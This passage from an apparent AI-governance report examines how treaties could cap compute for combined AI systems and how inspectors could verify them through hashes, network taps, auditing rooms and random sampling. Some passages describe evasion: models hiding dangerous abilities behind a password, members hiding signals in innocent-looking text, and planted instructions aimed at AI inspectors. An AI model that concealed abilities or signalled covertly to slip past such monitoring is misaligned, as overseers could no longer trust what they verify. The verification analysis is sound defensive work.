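Aguirre gives distillation as a worked example, but the result for the orchestrator is an inference from the definitions. Training TRINITY's coordinator changes only a small set of weights, but the members' answers determine which changes are kept. The members' training is therefore part of the coordinator's causal graph, and the coordinator's Training Compute would be larger than any member's. An operator could avoid the cap by replacing the coordinator with a good set of instructions, even if the two systems performed equally well.

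The cap on speed applies to all aggregates in the same way, because it counts the chips' total computation however many models they run. It is high enough that it would limit an enormous team of agents but not an ordinary assistant. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is the full speed of about 101,000 H100s, and three members on eight H100s each would use less than one four-thousandth of that. With members of 100 billion parameters, a system would have to generate about 500 million tokens a second to reach the cap.

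The definition of the rate also needs clarifying. Aguirre first describes it as the change in Output Compute from one output to the next. When a router uses a member for the first time, Output Compute rises by all the FLOP that went into training that member. If that member is one of the 8 × 10²³ FLOP models and the outputs are ten seconds apart, the rate would be 800 times the cap, even though the chips ran as usual. Aguirre then explains the rate in terms of the compute used to produce the next output, which seems intended to avoid this problem.

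Large data centres raise a similar doubt. Aguirre approximates the rate as the total speed of the cluster that runs the model. By that measure, a cluster serving a million unrelated customers could exceed the cap, even though each answer used very little compute.

Full tracing is also hard to apply to ordinary web data, because AI systems wrote much of the recent text on the web. On a strict reading, a developer who trained a small model on such text would have to add the training of every model that wrote any of it, except where people had reworked the text. Nobody has the records to do this. The calculation is more practical when a developer knows its sources, as it does when it distils from named models.

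Two aggregates with identical members could also have different totals depending on whether a person or a program chooses among the members. When several models compete and a person discards some of them, the discarded models don't count. They would seem to count if a program made the same selection, because different results from them could have changed the outcome.

### Limits in other proposals

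*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. Four give thresholds: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's plan, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues.

| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | MIRI draft | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited above (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
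| Post-training prohibited above (FLOP) | – | 10²³ | – | – |
| Running speed prohibited above (FLOP per second) | – | – | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Training needs a licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | – | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Running speed needs a licence or monitoring above (FLOP per second) | – | 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |

Aguirre's plan allows a single model as much training compute as a thousand models at MIRI's limit. For small aggregates, then, the level of the limit matters far more than whether the rule adds up the members' compute. Negotiators who settled on a limit of 10²⁷ would have little reason to worry about three models of 8 × 10²³ each.

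Miotti and colleagues also want to require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no compute threshold. This might apply to an orchestrator that makes its member models more useful, depending on whether a regulator regards those models as modified when their weights are unchanged.

Another draft treaty, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban developing "AI systems" above an agreed level of computing resources. "System" is a more helpful word than "training run" because it can describe a product with several models inside. But negotiators would still have to decide whether connecting finished models counts as developing a system, and whether to include the computing already used to train those models in the total.

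### Precedents from arms control

Arms-control negotiators have had to decide how to count things assembled from parts. START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, as Scher and colleagues recount. Under these limits, a missile with ten warheads counted as one missile and ten warheads. The treaty assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, so inspectors didn't have to open every missile to work out the total.

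An AI treaty could copy this by attributing to each product the full training compute of every model it calls, which is roughly what Output Compute does. But one model can serve thousands of products at once, whereas a warhead can only be on one missile at a time, so the same 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be counted in thousands of totals. The number of warheads on a missile is also a reasonable measure of how much damage it can do, but adding up training compute could overstate what a product can do, because ten models that make the same mistakes may be no better than one.

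A closer parallel is the 1976 treaty between the same two countries on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. It limited a single explosion to 150 kilotons. A group of explosions could exceed that in total, up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could identify and measure each one. The negotiators added this condition because a group of permitted explosions could hide a forbidden one.

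That approach would suit aggregates well. An operator could exceed the limit for a single model if inspectors could identify every member and confirm its training compute. But the approach wouldn't provide a sensible upper limit for the group, because nobody yet knows what the total training compute of several models means. Seismologists, by contrast, can add up explosive yields in kilotons and interpret the total.

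The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with combination more directly, by controlling listed precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Many precursors have ordinary uses and are dangerous mainly because of what a chemist can make from them. These controls work because chemists know which precursors can be used to make which weapons. Nobody has a similar list of which combinations of AI models produce a dangerous ability, and a change of orchestrator might suddenly create a new dangerous combination.

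### What should a treaty count?

The proposals and domestic laws suggest six possible units.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | A large new model, before it exists | Separately trained models that an operator combines, and all older models | A large run that produces a narrow, harmless model |
| Weights, with all the training behind them | Merges, and distilled models if the rule traces their teachers | Votes and orchestrators that follow written instructions | Merges that gain almost nothing |
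| Output | Every member behind an answer, whoever owns it | Small models that are powerful because of better algorithms | A simple program that asks a large model for one word |
| Running speed | Any very large operation, with one model or many | Small or slow aggregates | A data centre with many unrelated customers |
| Developer | A company that splits one project into many models | An operator that combines other companies' models | A company with many small, unrelated models |
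| Measured capability | A strong aggregate, however the operator built it | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal, and changes after the test | A system that scores well because it has seen the questions |

Counting by developer would add up the three new models in the example immediately, but it would also give a company that trained a hundred translation models with 10²² FLOP each the same total as one that trained a single general model with 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also give the wrong answer for the assistant built from A, B and C, because the operator trained only C.

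Measured capability is closest to what a treaty is meant to control. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to use it, but a model can't be tested before it is trained, which is also a problem for domestic laws. This is much less of a problem for aggregates, because their member models already exist and an operator can have the combined system tested before any customer uses it.

Under Aguirre's proposal, combining models can bring stricter requirements, but not every added model would do so. The proposal sorts AI systems into tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. His examples include GPT-4, which is strong only in generality, and a financial trading bot, which is strong in autonomy. A system that is strong in one respect faces no requirements during training. If an operator used GPT-4 to direct such bots, the combined system could be strong in two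 respects and move up a tier. It would then need national registration, as well as independent audits and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. Adding AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level, wouldn't move it up again, because a general system has to match experts across a broad range of tasks to count as strong in intelligence.

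No single unit works for both new models and combinations of existing ones. A reasonable treaty would keep the limit on training runs and use a total across models only to decide which aggregates operators must declare. If the declaration rule caught a harmless product by mistake, the operator would have to do some paperwork, whereas a ban with the same error would shut the product down. The Technical Body could then test the declared systems that seemed most capable and restrict any that failed.

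Even declarations could become numerous, because the 50 to 100 older models above 10²⁴ FLOP can form between 1,225 and 4,950 pairs, and adding a third member or changing the orchestrator creates more combinations. Inspectors could test only a small share of these combinations, so they would need to focus on products with many users, unusually strong members or access to outside tools.

The cost of checking is a reason to choose a simple rule. In Gan's model, two rival countries cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the agreement. As chips improve during a pause, a secret project can catch up faster, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months. The model doesn't include aggregates, and the figures depend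 on its assumptions. But if monitoring costs matter this much, a rough total based on records that inspectors already collect could be more useful than a trace of every computation behind an answer.

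## How could inspectors check what a combined system contains and can do?

A rule that makes operators declare their aggregates works only if inspectors can check the declarations. An operator who declares an aggregate is making four claims:

1. The declared members are the real ones.
2. The configuration that evaluators tested is the one in use.
3. The system's outputs came from that configuration.
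4. Nothing undeclared took part.

Researchers have proposed ways to check each claim, but they designed most of these methods for a single model, and many are still only proposals.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four subgoals. Inspectors must confirm that an operator reported its computing accurately (1.A) and that the reported work obeys the rules (1.B). They must also confirm that the operator's known data centres did no large unreported work (2.A) and that it has no hidden ones (2.B). Checking a combined system's members, configuration and outputs belongs to 1.A, and looking for undeclared help belongs to 2.A and 2.B. An operator that wants to cheat will choose whichever subgoal is easiest to evade, so the weakest one limits the whole regime. For example, if inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but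 only 20% of hidden data centres, the operator will build a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Closest view of the computation | Researchers with small budgets have broken such features |
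| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between machines | Some versions fit existing hardware | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, heat and similar signs | They fit existing hardware | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in private | Ready soonest | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
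| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with long precedent | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | May need no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

### Are the declared members the real ones?

Most of the technical methods start with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An operator can therefore give inspectors a file's hash as a commitment, which fixes the file's contents without revealing them. If the operator later produces a different file, its hash won't match the one the inspectors hold.

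*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes how rival states might use commitments. Under its sample rules, developers would commit to every version of a model saved during training, and to the scaffolds around it. A system could be used, even inside the company that built it, only if it was on a list of permitted models and scaffolds. Inspectors would identify members A, B and C by comparing their three hashes with that list.

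A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't show how its owner made it. A's owner could commit to the right weights and still report only half the compute used to train them. Inspectors can check a training history by rerunning short, randomly chosen stretches and seeing whether they get roughly the same weights. The owner could cheat by joining records from different runs, and random checks would rarely land on the joins. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding low-compute tests of every stretch, such as whether each saved version of the model has partly memorised the data it was last trained on. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that partial reruns were one to five years from being usable. The method also needs detailed records, which the owners of older models may not have kept.

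A weight merge should be easier to check. If the operator declares the parent models and the recipe, inspectors can repeat the merge with very little compute and compare the results. If the operator passes the merge off as an ordinary model, it will have no genuine training history for inspectors to rerun. Distillation is much harder to detect. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers tracking everything that all large models generate, so that a model's training data would reveal which models it was distilled from, and concludes that this is probably infeasible.

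### Is the tested configuration the one in use?

For a single model, Scher and Thiergart describe using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. During the test, the chip hashes the model's weights and code and signs the result with a private key. The chips that serve customers later do the same, and inspectors compare the two hashes. They considered this mostly solved in principle, and one to four years from practical use. But Nvidia's version at the time worked only with one chip, and nobody had tested it enough to trust it against a state.

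The commitment has to cover an aggregate's whole declared configuration, because the operator could change the orchestrator's instructions or the voting rule while every member's hash still matched. The operator can hash each item in the configuration, then hash the list of hashes to get one short string for the entire system.

That string changes completely whether the operator replaces A or corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that one model differs from another in only a few ways. This would help because developers often alter their models between outside testing and release. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a small edit has a large effect, as an edit to an orchestrator's instructions easily could.

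If the hardware isn't secure enough, inspectors can watch the original tests or repeat them later through the API. Repeating the tests is cheap and needs no new technology, but similar scores are weak evidence that two systems are identical.

Even a perfect match shows only that the operator is using the system that evaluators tested, not that the evaluators found everything it can do. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a model whose developer has locked a dangerous ability behind a password, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. In an aggregate, the orchestrator or another member could supply the password. Testing the members separately would then miss the ability, and testing the whole system would reveal it only if a test request led another part of the system to send the password.

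### Did the outputs come from that configuration?

Cankaya's design doesn't require the two sides to trust each other's chips. It records the traffic to and from groups of servers, then checks a small random sample:

1. Network taps copy everything that enters or leaves the servers, hash it, and send only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the original data and confirms that the taps sent nothing except correct hashes.
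3. The operator can also write a manifest, a list that matches groups of hashes to particular requests and answers.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into an auditing room inside its own data centre, with no outside connection except the controlled links for challenges and verdicts.
5. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and rerun the model.
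6. The computers then check that the work obeyed the rules, for example that the model was on the permitted list.
7. If all the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes they checked.

The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, so it can't prepare honest data for those alone.

A check can end early in three ways. If the operator can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model or settings, or something may have broken, so the inspectors investigate. If the computers in the auditing room disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating.

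Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, inspectors making 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, since the probability of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The table gives Cankaya's figures for other cases.

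| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million. Sampling is much better at finding common violations than rare ones. If one request in a million is false, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of including one. The formula also holds only if every check recognises a false record. If checks catch only half of them, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

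Cankaya argues that this may be enough to deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, since one discovery exposes it. Whether it is enough depends on how many violations the state needs to commit. A secret training run or a mass influence campaign would leave many false records, while one answer about a weapon might leave only one.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room. They let an operator prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or the conversation. In work that Cankaya cites, one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a single chip. An operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and make about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests were falsely reported. Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to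 take ten times as much computation, and treats the technique as a second choice until it matures.

The taps also need work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version in which processors that don't trust one another check each other's hashes. The design addresses whether operators reported their computing accurately and completely, but not whether the reported work was allowed. Cankaya's target is for monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Engineers still have to test the design against attackers.

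### Did anything undeclared take part?

An undeclared member could be running on the declared servers, in a hidden data centre, or at another company.

On the declared servers, inspectors can compare the work that the operator reported with the work that the machines did. If power meters suggest that the chips performed 100 units of computation and the declared requests explain only 70, the operator has to account for the other 30. Power readings are too imprecise to reveal a small extra model, such as TRINITY's coordinator, which is far smaller than the models it coordinates. Inspectors can also fill a machine's spare memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and ask for pieces of the data at short notice to check that it is still there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers, and hours for the disks.

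Baker and colleagues suggest finding hidden data centres by tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction. They also rely on people to report hidden projects, because large AI projects involve so many staff. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A firm that only connects other companies' models needs far fewer staff, so fewer people could report it.

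One problem specific to aggregates is that the orchestrator could send part of a task to another company's undeclared model and use the reply. The taps would record both messages, and the rerun would match because the reply is one of the recorded inputs. Inspectors would notice only if they examined where the orchestrator sent its messages. An accomplice posing as a customer could also copy text between the two systems by hand, and the records would then look like ordinary conversations. No inspection of the operator's servers would reliably catch this, though the method would be less useful because a person copies text slowly.

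### What combining models adds to the work

A pool of ten models allows 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections, minus the ten single models and the empty selection). Testing them all at one a day would take nearly three years, and adding an eleventh model would raise the number to 2,036.

A list of permitted configurations makes inspection manageable, because the operator needs approval only for the combinations it wants to use. Comparing a configuration with the list is simple and uses existing technology. Most of the effort goes into testing each configuration before approving it. A plain router needs less testing, because tests of its ten members already show the limits of what it can do.

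The operator in the running example can't hash A, because it uses A through an API and has never had its weights. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes remote checks on other companies' components, including those behind APIs, as an open problem. A's owner could also lie about which model it is serving. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes this threat in its review of twenty ways to govern AI systems in use.

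A signed certificate with each answer would help most. The owner's chip would confirm that a model with a particular hash had produced this answer to this request, and the operator would store the certificate for inspectors. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have already released a limited version of this system as open-source software. But the certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and current chips may have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty methods had some commercial technology behind them but rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the service. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven methods they both assessed.

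**Members in other countries.** An inspector with full access to the operator may have no right to enter the data centre that runs B. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can avoid some hardware checks by renting computers in another jurisdiction. A treaty could restrict operators to members that run in participating countries. That rule would be simple to write but would exclude some products. The treaty could instead ask owners to run their models in a neutral data centre that several states build and guard together. Inspectors would have better access, but the states would first have to build the centre and persuade companies to put their most valuable files there.

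A looser arrangement might be easier to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force as a template for overseeing compute without a formal treaty. Its members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Peer review of this kind could establish whether B's country supervises its companies properly, but not which model answered a particular request.

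**Updates between test and use.** If A's owner changes the model, the next certificate should show a new hash, which should prompt a retest. This takes little extra work once certificates exist. Until then, inspectors depend on the owner to announce updates, or on repeated API tests, which detect only changes big enough to alter the results.

Rerunning a language model on the same input can produce a different answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. This can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, after which the rest of the answer may differ. Cankaya argues that an exact rerun is possible if the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips handled together at each step. Only the last of these changes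 while a model is running. Baker and colleagues add that the operator must record the starting values for any random choices.

Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion parameters, using software that isn't yet efficient. Statistical checks that tolerate small differences are another option. For an orchestrated system, inspectors should rerun each call separately with its recorded input. If they reran the whole conversation, one changed word in A's draft could lead the orchestrator to consult C instead of B, and the two versions would have little in common. Inspectors also need a copy of every web page or tool result the system used, since the originals may have changed.

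If an answer takes five calls to models in three data centres, each site would need taps and an auditing room, and inspectors would have to confirm that text leaving one site reached the next unchanged. Each site could rerun its own part, so no weights would have to move. The sites would also have to agree on how to divide messages before hashing them, because Cankaya's simplest taps split traffic without regard to where messages begin or end. If one country refused access, inspectors would lack part of the answer's history.

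Sampling also takes more work. If each answer uses five calls and 1% of answers contain one false call, checking 300 complete answers still gives a 95% chance of finding a false call, but inspectors must rerun 1,500 calls. Checking 300 separate calls gives only a 45% chance, because 0.2% of calls are false.

Inspectors need to sample a rarely used member's records separately. Suppose a router sends one request in a thousand to C, and half of C's records are false. If inspectors checked 300 records chosen at random from the whole system, they would have a 14% chance of finding one of these false records. If they checked ten of C's records instead, the chance would be 99.9%.

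Every site must also store conversations in case inspectors ask for them. Some AI companies now promise certain customers that they will store nothing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification would conflict with such promises. They suggest, among other things, exempting customers who use very little computing. The operator of an aggregate could exploit that exemption by spreading its calls across many small accounts.

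**Deciding who is at fault.** When a rerun doesn't match the original result, the operator may have lied, A's owner may have changed the model, or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, so that a state can't dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction and a harmless fault doesn't destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring whoever should be the first to notice a violation to report it, and treating silence as a sign of complicity. An aggregate's operator could be required to report any certificate that didn't match the declared member, which would need no technology beyond the certificates.

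### Why aggregates may be easier to inspect than they seem

However complicated an aggregate is, its strongest models still come from large data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify because it is physical, measurable and concentrated in few hands. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. One inspection of a model's owner would also serve every product that calls that model, so inspectors might need to visit ten owners rather than a thousand operators.

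This argument is strong for commercial members that never leave their owners' data centres, but weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can copy. A large model takes thousands of chips to train but far fewer to run, and the methods of Baker and colleagues are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably infeasible to monitor every copy of a model that can run on consumer hardware. An aggregate of small open models could therefore escape most of the checks described here, though it might also be less capable.

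Aggregates also leave more readable evidence than single models, because an orchestrator and its members usually exchange text. Cankaya chose to record text because it reveals more about the purpose of the work than other data would. The draft's sample rules would also require agents to communicate in a way people can follow.

Readable logs can still be incomplete or misleading. TRINITY's coordinator chooses members using internal numbers, so a log records its choices but not its reasons. Members might also learn to hide signals in innocent-looking text. People could not read all the logs because there would be far too many, so Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors inside the auditing room. These inspectors would have to resist instructions that any member of the aggregate could plant in the text they examine.

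### What other treaties suggest

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many countries, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Inspection by an institution is a better fit for an aggregate with members in three countries, because a shared inspectorate could trace an answer through all three. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps cameras and seals at nuclear sites and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.

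Treaties often let a country demand a special inspection if it suspects cheating, but countries tend not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. For aggregates, the trigger could be a configuration that isn't on the permitted list, or outgoing messages that the operator can't explain.

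Nuclear inspectors have also had to examine things they weren't allowed to see. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and reports only whether the warhead passed. The auditing room applies the same idea to AI. But in three decades, arms-control researchers have succeeded in building electronics that both sides trust only when the job was extremely simple, so Cankaya would give each side its own computer and compare the results.

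Earlier treaties are a limited guide to inspecting AI. The chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 mostly still work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate for aggregates would also need people who understand orchestration, and it would compete for them with the companies it inspects. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

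### How soon could this work?

*Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and create at least one data centre that both sides trusted. This forecast deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as efficient training across many scattered sites and sensitive military uses. Other experts' estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

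The forecast covers data-centre rules in general, and *Verification for International AI Governance* is less confident about aggregates, which it calls a particularly thorny problem. A developer might combine smaller models to get around safeguards, and it isn't clear which tests would detect this. One of the paper's suggestions is to require strict declarations of how data and commands flow between models, to show that no declared model is secretly directing other powerful ones.

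For a commercial aggregate, much of that information already exists in the orchestrator's instructions and logs, so an honest operator could declare it fairly easily. To catch a dishonest one, inspectors would need the taps, certificates and auditing rooms, which are much less mature. Until those are ready, inspectors could collect commitments, repeat tests through APIs and interview staff. These methods could expose careless operators and some dishonest ones, but a state determined to hide a member could probably defeat them.
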